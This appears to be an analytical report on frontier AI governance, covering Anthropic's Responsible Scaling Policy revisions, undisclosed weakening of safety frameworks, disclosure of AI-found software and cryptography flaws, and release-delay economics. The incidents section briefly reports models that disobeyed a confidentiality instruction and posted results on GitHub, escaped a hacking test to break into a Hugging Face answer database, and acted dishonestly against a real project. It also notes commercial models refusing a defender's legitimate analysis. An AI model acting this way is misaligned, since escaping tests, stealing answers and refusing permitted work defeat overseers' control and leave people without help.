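Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and removed those commitments. An appendix on competitors contains the only remaining promises to delay:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
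| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can argue strongly that it is safe | Delay as needed until its own risk reduction is at least as good |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A model is "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview did not meet that test, so neither promise to delay would have applied even to that model.

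In the earlier delay game's terms, Anthropic used to promise to delay regardless of what its rivals did, which could leave it with the worst payoff. Now it promises to delay when its rivals are equally careful or too far behind to benefit. This conditional promise fits Bicchieri's description of someone who follows a social norm rather than a moral principle. But if rivals adopted the same conditions, each company would wait for strong evidence about the others, and all of them could keep releasing models in the meantime.

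Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* clarified that the company could still pause whenever it thought fit, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). Any company has that freedom, so the clarification restored no commitment. Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect in July, still includes the appendix on competitors.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

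Anthropic's main reason is that overall risk depends on what every developer does. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic also found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. One company might also be unable to achieve some of the safeguards at the higher levels. Anthropic cites RAND, a research organisation, which considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

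Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gives as a further reason that the old policy put Anthropic under enormous pressure to conclude that its models lacked dangerous abilities, because admitting otherwise could force a pause. He doesn't think this led the company to make unreasonable judgments. Even so, the pressure is a serious objection to strict thresholds that a developer applies to itself, since the people measuring the danger work for the company that would have to stop.

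Anthropic replaced the old promises with a public list of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. The reports cover released models and any internal models that the company thinks pose significant additional risks. Outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, first reacted badly to the change but came to see it more favourably. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and thought it better to admit this than to keep a promise it would not follow. But they worried that the change made the release of unacceptably risky models more likely and gave other companies an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. In their view, a pause would have been a dramatic warning to governments, and a report that calls the risk unacceptable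 and then justifies the release would attract much less attention. They also thought that Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it believed its own argument about collective action.

Other critics focused on trust. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments". A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had called the policy binding and invited people to hold the company to it.

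The collective action problem was just as real in 2023, when Anthropic wrote that its competitors' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable. The likely cost of keeping its promise to pause had since risen. The company met the ASL-3 standard in May 2025 at what it considered a reasonable cost, but restructured the policy before it reached levels where compliance might have been ruinous. Anthropic explained the change at length, which suggests that it knew people expected it to keep the promise. No legislature had copied the promise, so the law did not prevent the change.

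### What companies do not mention when they revise a framework

Anthropic announced the end of its promise to pause, but many smaller changes are harder to notice. To count them, Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions from the seven companies that had issued more than one numbered or dated version. The full collection has 43 versions of frameworks from the twelve companies, including files that a company replaced without a new version number.

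A commitment is any statement that binds the company to a practice, whether the wording is as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what the commitment covered, what triggered it or how strongly it bound the company. The next step was to read the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, and ask whether a reader would learn about the change from that alone. xAI published no account for any of its four revisions. The other eight contained 392 material changes, including new commitments:

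| What the company's account tells a reader | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What changed, at least in general terms, and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
| Which commitment or type of commitment changed, but not how | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing that identifies the change | 118 | 30% |

The strict measure counts a change as silent unless the account shows what happened to it, and by that measure 64% of changes were silent. The rate falls to 30% on the lenient measure, which accepts any mention of the right type of commitment. The strict rate ranged from 48% for Google DeepMind's latest revision to 86% for Microsoft's. When Zhu counts whole sections of a framework instead of individual commitments, the strict rate falls to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

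OpenAI promised in 2023 to "continue to enable" outside research and government access. Version 2 of its framework kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentioned this. Google DeepMind once gave a doubling of the pace of AI development as its example of a dangerous acceleration, but removed the figure in a revision that it said had "sharpened" its definitions. Meta was more open about a larger change, stating in its changelog that a high-risk result now led to "Deploy with mitigations" instead of "Do not release".

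In Version 2.2, Anthropic promised to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The only one listed was hacking, for which Anthropic said it would consider tiered access or a phased release. Version 3.0 dropped the list without comment. That change looks more important in hindsight, because six weeks later Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. The old text would not have required the restriction, but it had already described both the danger and the remedy.

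Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. That figure excludes 173 new commitments. If each of those counts as a strengthening, the share of changes that weakened a framework falls to 48%. This is generous, since a new commitment may be trivial, but it is an important qualification to any claim that the frameworks are getting weaker overall. Zhu also counted changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakenings. Without these, 70% of the changes to existing commitments were weakenings.

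Companies were less likely to make clear that they had weakened a commitment than that they had strengthened one. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%, because companies mentioned the subject of the change about as often in both cases. Zhu doesn't infer that companies meant to hide the weakenings, because the people who write changelogs may be more interested in what they have added.

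The method has serious limits. Claude models, made by one of the companies under study, Anthropic, helped with the first round of coding and did all the reliability checks. Only Zhu reviewed the results by hand. Two other Claude models agreed well with Zhu on which changes were material, but much less on which ones the companies had announced. Their agreement on announcements was 0.59 and 0.60, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The usual minimum for even a tentative conclusion is 0.667.

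The lenient rate is especially uncertain because it fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. It is safer to conclude that companies leave out much of the detail than to rely on an exact figure. Zhu also makes no comparison with other industries, so 64% might be normal for documents of this kind.

California already requires companies to justify revisions to their frameworks, and the EU code requires a changelog that covers how and why the framework changed. A company can meet either requirement in general terms, without listing what it altered. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions that companies completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five that came later. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had no effect, but they show no sign of improvement.

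Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A redline, which marks every edit to the old text, would meet most of this requirement with little effort. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, though not for version 3.0, the largest. The redline for version 3.1 marked all five material changes, two of which the written summaries alone would have left undisclosed on the strict measure. It did not indicate whether those two strengthened or weakened the commitment, so readers would have to work that out. The EU's AI Office, which receives each updated framework within five business days, could already make these comparisons itself.

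## Disclosing dangerous findings and incidents

A developer can't choose when one of its models will find a serious flaw in someone else's software or break out of a test, and when that happens it has to decide, often quickly, whom to tell and how much to say. For software flaws, Anthropic adopted a practice from computer security called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, allows a set time for a fix, usually 90 days, and then publishes the details.

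### How security researchers arrived at 90 days

In the 1990s, researchers who reported flaws privately often found that the vendor did nothing. Many began posting full details on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which started in 1993. Users could then protect themselves and the vendor had to respond, but attackers read the same lists. In October 2001, after a summer of fast-spreading worms, Scott Culp of Microsoft's security response centre called the practice of publishing full details "information anarchy". Supporters replied that vendors hurried only when someone embarrassed them.

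Compromises had begun to appear by then. In 2000 a researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy published a policy that gave vendors five working days to answer a report before the finder was free to publish. The same year, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passed reports from finders to vendors, set a 45-day limit for disclosure, whether or not a patch was ready. People accepted the need for a deadline well before they agreed on its length, much as coastal states agreed that they owned their continental shelves before they agreed on the boundaries.

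Google did most to make 90 days the standard deadline. In 2014 it set up Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software. The team published any flaw that the vendor had not fixed within 90 days. In January 2015 it released details of a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's patch was due, and Microsoft objected publicly. Tech Brew recalled the dispute in 2026, when the findings from Claude Mythos Preview raised the same problem. Google soon added a 14-day grace period for vendors with a patch on the way. Since 2021 it has also generally waited 30 days after a patch before publishing, to give users time to install it. The international standard on disclosing flaws, ISO/IEC 29147, first appeared in 2014. It explains how vendors should receive reports and publish advice but sets no deadline.

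The disclosure deadline could spread without a law because whoever finds a flaw can enforce it alone. Microsoft could complain about Project Zero but couldn't stop it from publishing. A researcher who thinks a system card is too thin has no comparable way to pressure the developer.

### Why a deadline can beat both extremes

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard argument for a deadline, which Ashish Arora and colleagues worked out. A coordinator decides how long to keep a flaw secret, and the vendor decides when to patch it. A vendor with no deadline tends to take too long, because it pays for the patch while its users suffer most of the harm from attacks. Immediate publication hurries the vendor but exposes users until the patch is ready. The best deadline is long enough for the vendor to write a patch and short enough to make it start.

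Suppose a vendor can patch a flaw in 4 weeks at a cost of 100, in 12 weeks for 30, or in 40 weeks for 10. Users lose 2 a week while the flaw is secret, because a few attackers find it anyway. Once the flaw is public, users lose 20 a week until the vendor patches it. The vendor bears a quarter of these losses, say through lost customers.

| When the finder publishes | When the vendor patches | Users' losses | Cost of the patch | Total |
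|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Week 40 | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| After 12 weeks | Week 12 | 24 | 30 | 54 |
| After 4 weeks | Week 12 | 168 | 30 | 198 |
| Immediately | Week 12 | 240 | 30 | 270 |

With no deadline, the vendor waits until week 40 to patch, because that costs it 30, while patching in week 12 would cost it 36. A 12-week deadline raises the cost of waiting until week 40 to 156, so the vendor patches on time. A 4-week deadline does more harm than no deadline. Meeting it would cost the vendor 102 and missing it only 72, so the vendor misses it, and users are exposed to a publicly known flaw for eight weeks.

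According to Landolt and colleagues, this reasoning holds only if attackers don't already know about the flaw, the vendor can patch it before someone else finds it, and attackers take so long to work out the flaw from the patch that most users have updated by then. If attackers know about the flaw from the start, users in the example lose 20 a week whatever the finder does, and 12 weeks of silence only keeps users from taking precautions.

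Some researchers doubt that finding flaws helps much even when the conditions hold. Rescorla, whom Landolt and colleagues cite, found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws substantially improves software.

AI weakens all three conditions. Several people with similar models can find the same flaw with little effort, and turning a patch into an attack now takes hours instead of days or weeks. It isn't obvious whether deadlines should therefore be shorter or longer. Secrecy is less valuable when others can quickly find the same flaw, which is a reason to shorten deadlines, but a vendor that suddenly receives hundreds of reports needs more time.

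Landolt and colleagues propose moving the decision to the AI developer. In their model, giving attackers and defenders a new AI system at the same time doesn't help defenders and can hurt them, because a defender has to test a patch and wait for users to install it, while an attacker needs only one working attack. Defenders do better if they get the system first. Mozilla, for example, used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before any public release of the system. The argument supports a head start like the one Project Glasswing gave its partners. But a panel of language models estimated what each side could do with AI, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

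### The software flaws that Claude found

Outside security firms check which of the possible software flaws Claude finds are real, and people review the reports, starting with the most serious. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the software's maintainers then hear about the flaw privately and get time to fix it before the details become public. In May, Anthropic described the industry's convention as publishing the details 90 days after discovery, or around 45 days after a patch is released if the patch comes first.

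The number of reports has grown much faster than the number of patches. The May figures come from the Cloud Security Alliance, and the November figures come from Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to open-source projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |

By November, maintainers had known about every flaw in the May count for more than five months. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, at least 967 of the flaws were still unpatched as far as Anthropic knew. Some projects may have fixed flaws without telling the company, but that seems unlikely to account for most of the 967.

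The deadline in the example works because the vendor can patch in 12 weeks but prefers to wait. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and a threat to publish doesn't give them more time. If a project can't fix a flaw within 90 days with reasonable effort, publication exposes its users without speeding up the fix.

Large organisations have coped better. While Anthropic was checking and reporting its first Firefox flaw, Claude found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla asked Anthropic to send all its findings in bulk without validating each one first. Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing partner, put over five times as many patches as usual into one release.

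If Anthropic publishes hundreds of unpatched flaws on schedule, it will expose them to attackers, but withholding them would teach maintainers that the deadline means little. In June the security company VulnCheck counted 10 findings that had passed the 90-day limit without publication and another 168 that would reach it within a month. It also thought Anthropic's policy was contradictory about when details would be published. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been patched and that outsiders had to trust Anthropic's figures.

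Both critics treated publication as something Anthropic owed, and VulnCheck measured that obligation in days. Their criticism is better evidence of a norm than most complaints about system cards, because the 90-day figure came from outside the AI industry and Anthropic had adopted it in writing. By November the dashboard included details of flaws whose disclosure window had closed. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says the company wants to keep existing best practice while preparing for the pace and scale of AI tools, which leaves it room to change the timing.

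Glasswing's partners were at first under confidentiality agreements, which Tech Brew reports they had asked for. Anthropic later let them share findings more widely. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that regulators had privately pressed for this because the programme left out most financial supervisors. A bank outside the programme may run the same software as a partner.

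### Incidents that developers report about themselves

Coordinated disclosure depends on the finder and the vendor being different organisations. When a developer's own model causes an incident, the developer is usually the first to know and has the most to lose from publicity, so nobody is well placed to give it a deadline.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed two such incidents on consecutive days. In the first, an unreleased model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, got onto the internet and posted the results on GitHub. In the second, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards and a more capable unreleased model escaped from a hacking test and broke into a Hugging Face database that held the test's answers.

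| Incident | Who told the public | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model posts results on GitHub | OpenAI | At least 10 weeks later |
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face, July | OpenAI | The same month, with a fuller report on 26 August |
| Claude Mythos 5 acts against a real software project during a UK test, July | The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic | Detailed reports in October |

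Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried* points out that OpenAI celebrated the first model's mathematical results two months before it mentioned the GitHub incident. OpenAI responded well in other ways. It logged the misbehaviour, withdrew a model its staff liked using, and put it back into internal use only after improving the safeguards. But the mathematics announcement gave readers only the good news about the model.

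OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in much more quickly, probably in part because another company was the victim and could have told the story first. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, OpenAI admitted in the August report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the incident to a new aircraft falling on people during a test flight in comments to Transformer. If that comparison holds, outsiders have a claim to know about accidents in testing even if they never use the model.

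The incident in the UK test also involved two organisations that each had something to explain. Anthropic's model had misbehaved, and the institute had run the test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The institute said no harm resulted, and Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". When a government tester and a developer both hold the records, neither can easily omit facts that the other knows.

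A developer can reasonably delay disclosing an incident for the days or weeks it may need to stop the model, close the security gap the model used and warn anyone affected. After that, secrecy mostly protects the developer's reputation and leaves other developers to run similar tests without knowing what went wrong. No law seems to have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, although it was among the most serious AI security incidents anyone had made public.

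Early disclosure may still be catching on. On 30 July, soon after OpenAI's announcements, Anthropic reported its own three break-ins. It may have been following OpenAI's example or have planned to report them anyway. Neither company has promised to report every such incident within a fixed time, so critics can't hold them to a deadline like the 90-day limit.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography keeps data private using mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a reasonable time. When a model finds a shortcut to solving one, the right way to disclose it depends on who already relies on that problem being hard.

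In July, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was still a candidate for a US government standard. ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* reports that the attack cut the estimated effort of breaking HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, and that the designers withdrew the scheme the next day. Delaying publication would have achieved nothing, because nobody yet relied on HAWK.

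In November, Anthropic had results on lattice cryptography, the basis of two standards meant to withstand future quantum computers. It showed drafts to the US government and to outside cryptographers, 21 of whom formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group. The attack in those results turned out not to be a practical threat. According to Hindustan Times' *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?*, it would need a quantum computer and more operations than there are atoms in the observable universe.

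By the time Anthropic published on 30 November, rumours had been spreading for days that AI had broken the internet's encryption. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, one person who said he had been briefed posted the paper's title in scrambled form, and others unscrambled it by the next morning. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, notes that people took the new review group itself as a sign of disaster. The mathematician Elliot Glazer blamed the secrecy for a needless panic. He was right that this result didn't need hiding, but Anthropic could hardly have been sure of that before specialists checked it.

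The joint statement that Anthropic and OpenAI published on 5 December concerns different weaknesses, in algorithms that are in use. The companies withheld the names of the algorithms, the methods and the dates of discovery. Without the dates, outsiders can't tell whether the companies waited more than 90 days. They had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, which gave it much of the coordinator's role in Arora's model. The companies said there was no immediate threat, and promised to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

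*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said the discovery was new and valid. This is some outside confirmation, but the US National Security Agency (NSA) had briefed the centre, so the check may not have been fully independent.

### The request to pause

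Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, adds that the companies and the government had been discussing the matter since the summer, and that Google had also reported progress, though less. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had paused. The joint statement announced no pause and defended continued testing.

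Asking finders to stop looking goes well beyond coordinated disclosure, in which vendors have often asked them to wait before publishing. A finder who stops can't prove afterwards that the search was worthwhile.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser draws this distinction in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She accepts that researchers should disclose threats to working systems carefully, and that experts may need time to assess them and prepare a response. But she objects to slowing the research itself, because people trust a cryptographic system on the grounds that many have tried to break it and failed. She also argues that a pause in a few American laboratories wouldn't stop an adversary from making the same discovery. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that.

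The joint statement cites her, and its account partly supports her. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, so a third presumably could too, although it is unclear from the statement whether they found the same ones. The best open-weight models are only months behind the leaders, so a short pause would gain little time compared with the years it takes to replace an algorithm.

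The NSA's worry about theft is harder to answer. If adversaries would need a year to find a weakness themselves but could steal the finding in a week, research that makes the weakness easier to exploit also makes the theft more damaging. The companies say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. Whether the research should continue depends heavily on how good that security is, and outsiders know little about it.

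### A flaw that no vendor can patch

The owner of a piece of software can fix an ordinary flaw in it. A widely used cryptographic algorithm is built into browsers, bank systems, phones and industrial equipment from thousands of suppliers, and none of them can repair a flaw in its mathematics. They have to replace the algorithm, and some have to replace the hardware too.

Governments expect replacing vulnerable encryption to take years. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that a US executive order moved the deadline for federal systems from 2035 to 2030, and that Google has set itself a target of 2029. British guidance asks large organisations to have a plan by 2028 and to finish by 2035. Replacing encryption also can't protect messages that someone has already copied. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*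 reports the NSA's warning that attackers are storing encrypted data now to read it later.

In the earlier example, a 90-day limit would leave users worse off than total secrecy if replacement took five years, or 260 weeks. Assume users again lose 2 a week while the method is secret and 20 a week once it is public, and leave aside the cost of replacement. They would lose 520 under total secrecy, but 4,984 if the method were published in full after 12 weeks and replacement took just as long. Even if publication halved the replacement time, they would lose 2,384.

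A warning that leaves out the method can do better than either full disclosure or secrecy. If it halves the replacement time to 130 weeks but hints enough to attackers to raise losses to 3 a week, users lose 390 in total. If the hint raises losses above 4 a week, secrecy is better. A warning's value therefore depends on how much it speeds up replacement and how much it reveals.

The government and the companies chose this middle course in December. On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to hurry, and three days later the companies explained part of the reason. The warning seems to have prompted action. According to Mowshowitz, Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a common method of public-key cryptography. But such announcements can help other researchers guess where to look.

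Withholding the method for years has drawbacks too, because cryptographers can't test the claim or learn which related systems share the weakness. In November, the review group had asked AI developers to report what they tried, which systems withstood the attacks and how much effort they spent. Developers could share much of that with selected cryptographers long before they publish an attack.

In Arora's model, the vendor works faster because it knows when the details will be published. Anthropic and OpenAI have set no date for publishing their methods. They could wait until enough systems have replaced the weak algorithms, but someone would still have to decide how many may be left unprotected at publication. If they waited for the US federal deadline in 2030, British organisations following their government's timetable could still be up to five years from finishing.

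## What delay costs and earns a developer

In the earlier delay game, a developer that waited while its rival released got nothing. Real developers usually lose less, because they can sell a restricted model to some customers and may gain in other ways from holding it back. Whether a practice needs outside enforcement depends on how much of the loss those gains offset.

### Lost sales and what makes up for them

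In October 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered critics with a list of nine safety decisions that he said had cost the company money. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) highlights two, holding Mythos back for four months and turning away firms under Chinese control. Amodei has said that leaving the Chinese market cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars and that withholding Mythos also hurt the company commercially.

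The four-month delay runs from February, when Anthropic had already trained a Mythos-class model, to the public release in June, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026). Ordinary testing would have taken part of that time anyway. The delay was 63 days if counted from the announcement of Project Glasswing on 7 April.

A model earns more per week when it is new than when it is about to be replaced. Suppose it earns 10 units a week while it is the best available and 3 a week once rivals match it after 17 weeks, and a successor replaces it after 26 weeks. A developer that sells it at once earns 197 units. One that waits nine weeks earns 107, losing about a third of the selling time but 46% of the income. Selling to vetted partners for 2 units a week during the wait would recover a fifth of the loss. If the developer had only enough computers to meet half the demand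 in those nine weeks, waiting would cost it 45 units instead of 90.

Restriction can also protect a model from copying. Competitors can train a cheaper model on a better model's answers, a practice called distillation. Axios reports that Fable 5 passed some distillation requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Stratechery takes seriously the fear that rapid copying will keep frontier labs from ever recovering their costs. A developer would therefore want a safeguard against distillation even if it had no interest in safety.

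With Fable, Anthropic began keeping all usage data for 30 days, even from business customers whose data it had promised not to keep. The company gave safety as the reason and said it would not train on the data. Stratechery suspects that it eventually will if customers accept the change, because records of real use are so valuable for training.

A reputation for caution helps with hiring as well. Stratechery argues that OpenAI lost its lead partly because many talented people left, often for Anthropic. Restricting access may also reduce legal risk, because a developer that vets its users, binds them by contract and logs what they do can defend itself better than one that sells the same tool to anyone. This protection matters little if victims are unlikely to win damages.

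### A head start for defenders

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt and colleagues model the choice of a release date as a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker.

1. The developer picks a number of weeks during which only the defender has the new model. It can also release to both at once, or to neither.
2. The defender and the attacker race over each software flaw. The defender has to find it, write a patch, test the patch and ship it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an attack, or work backwards from a patch that the defender has shipped.
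3. Each attempt at a step takes a week and succeeds with a probability that depends on the player's AI model.
4. A working attack does damage every week, in proportion to the share of users without the patch. About 11% of users install it each week.
5. The developer works out how the other two will play and chooses the period that gives it the highest payoff. Its payoff is the defender's result minus a cost for every week of delay.

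Anyone can see why the order of access matters by adding up the average waiting times for a single flaw. A step with a 25% chance of success each week takes four weeks on average. With the probabilities that Landolt and colleagues use for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the totals are:

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attack ready | Patch shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Neither; both use Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
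| Both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model speeds both up but leaves the attacker ahead. On average, the defender ships first only if it has the better model to itself for long enough.

For two flaws, the best period was 24 weeks, which improved the defender's result by 3.48 units compared with immediate release. One unit is the damage from a week of attacks on users who have no patch. Anthropic's 63 days, or nine weeks, were well short of 24 weeks, but attackers still didn't get the full model in June because Fable 5 had safeguards.

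Nobody has measured the probabilities. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play a panel of five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and estimate them from test results and system cards. They drew 150 sets of values from the range of the panel's answers for each of four transitions from one model to the next. A period of early access was the developer's best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws, with the highest figure for the transition from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. These percentages reflect how far the five disagreed about the models. Five copies of one model may well share the same mistakes, and the percentages don't account for errors in the game's design.

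The weekly cost of delay matters more to whether waiting is in the developer's own interest. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on this cost and assumed 0.05 units, so a 24-week delay costs the developer 1.2 units. They also assumed that the developer cares about the defender's losses as much as the defender does. If the developer gave those losses only about a third of that weight, waiting 24 weeks would be no better for it than releasing immediately. They acknowledge that a real developer may choose a shorter delay than society would want.

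The game also leaves out rival developers. If another company releases an equally good model in the fifth week, attackers can use that one, and further delay by the first developer no longer helps defenders. Early access is therefore cheapest and most useful when a developer has a clear lead, as Anthropic did for about a month.

### Who waits when a developer withholds a model

When a developer gives selected defenders early access to a model, everyone else has to wait. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that a spy agency or a well-funded criminal group may be able to steal the model, distil it, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign equivalent. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software usually can't. Restricting access may therefore delay these defenders more than the attackers people worry about most.

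In Commey's model, each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ per year, so the chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After a year, 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still have no substitute, so a public release would help a larger share of the defenders. If the rates were reversed, it would help a larger share of the attackers.

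The best reason to restrict a model even when substitutes exist is that opportunistic attackers would never look for one, so public release gives them nearly the full benefit of the model. Safeguards can deter many of these attackers even on downloadable models, although an expert could remove the safeguards.

Early access helps only if the chosen defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. With Commey's illustrative figures, the chance of this is about 33% for a 63-day period, 58% for the 24 weeks in the other model, and 72% for 1.72 years, the best length in Commey's main example. In another of Commey's examples, where attackers find substitutes quickly and defenders take two years on average to protect themselves, a year of early access succeeds only 11% of the time.

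Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with safeguards was best in 44% of them, early access followed by publication in 31%, indefinite control in 18%, and publication with few restrictions in 7%. Commey stresses that these shares depend heavily on the range of assumptions. With a wider range, indefinite control was best in 32%. The result is still a useful check on Landolt and colleagues, whose figure of 80% to 95% comes from a comparison that doesn't include safeguarded open weights as a separate choice.

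One case supports the concern about defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, commercial models refused to analyse the attackers' commands because the material looked malicious. The company finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines. But open weights don't help everyone, because some open-weight models need hardware that few small organisations have. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for running its Kimi K3 model.

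Developers don't bear most of these losses. Controlled access protects their subscriptions, usage data and customers' dependence on them, whether or not it makes anyone safer. Commey therefore expects some developers to restrict access more than they should. Others may publish too freely because open weights attract users or undercut a competitor's product, while other people suffer the misuse. Weak liability allows both mistakes and makes a developer's choice of policy poor evidence of which policy is safest.

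### Whether the warnings are marketing

People have suspected since GPT-2 that developers call their models dangerous to get attention. Romero (2026), in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, is still unsure whether OpenAI was advertising in 2019, though he leans towards thinking it was sincere. As for Mythos, he reasons that a company must have good grounds for giving up so much money.

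Withholding a model costs a company a lot of money only if the model is good, so this argument assumes part of what it is meant to prove. A company with a disappointing model could announce that the model was too dangerous to sell and lose very little. The decision to withhold is convincing only together with evidence from people the company doesn't control.

There was plenty of such evidence for Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute had tested it, and Mozilla had used it to find roughly ten times as many flaws in Firefox as with Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic's partners would also have noticed a false claim. Stratechery sympathized with the cynics but thought the cautious rollout was justified.

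Anthropic did not invent the danger, but the charge that it publicised a real danger because doing so was good for business is harder to dismiss. A security team that hears an AI system can break into its software has a reason to want that system. Anthropic then released Fable 5 only two months after saying that the public should not have Mythos Preview. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company did so because it was more confident in the safeguards. A company that needed the revenue might have said the same, though the safeguards did exist and government testers examined them later that month.

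Warnings that embarrass the developer are easier to believe. When OpenAI described how its models had broken into Hugging Face, it advertised their abilities to some extent, but it also gave customers a reason to worry about its security.

### Whether the real reason is scarce computing capacity

A developer without enough computing power to serve everyone has to limit access, and safety is a more flattering reason to give than a shortage. By Amodei's account, Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, faster than the company had planned for. It was planning for its computing power to grow tenfold in a year, or about 1.8 times in a quarter. Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview just after that quarter at five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6, and a high price is one way to ration a scarce product.

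But a shortage of capacity would better explain a limit on how much people use a model than a limit on who uses it or for what. Anthropic chose partners whose software mattered to many other people, confined them to security work, and gave them up to $100 million of free use. This seems an unlikely way to save capacity, although 50 organisations need far less of it than the general public.

Scarce computing capacity may have made the April decision easier, but it can't explain the restrictions still in place after June. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying model, so answering a question takes about as much computing power on either. Anthropic therefore saves almost no computing power by selling one to everyone and the other only to vetted users.

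OpenAI was more open about its capacity, which it gave as one reason for Astra's limited first release. It also had security reasons for caution. A developer that lacks the capacity for a wider release gives up little by being cautious, so only a release for which it had capacity to spare can show whether it would delay for safety alone.

### Whether the rules favour established firms

Aidan Gomez runs Cohere, a smaller developer. In September he argued that the leading labs' calls for stricter safety could help them keep their lead by letting them set the standards for everyone else, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has made a similar accusation.

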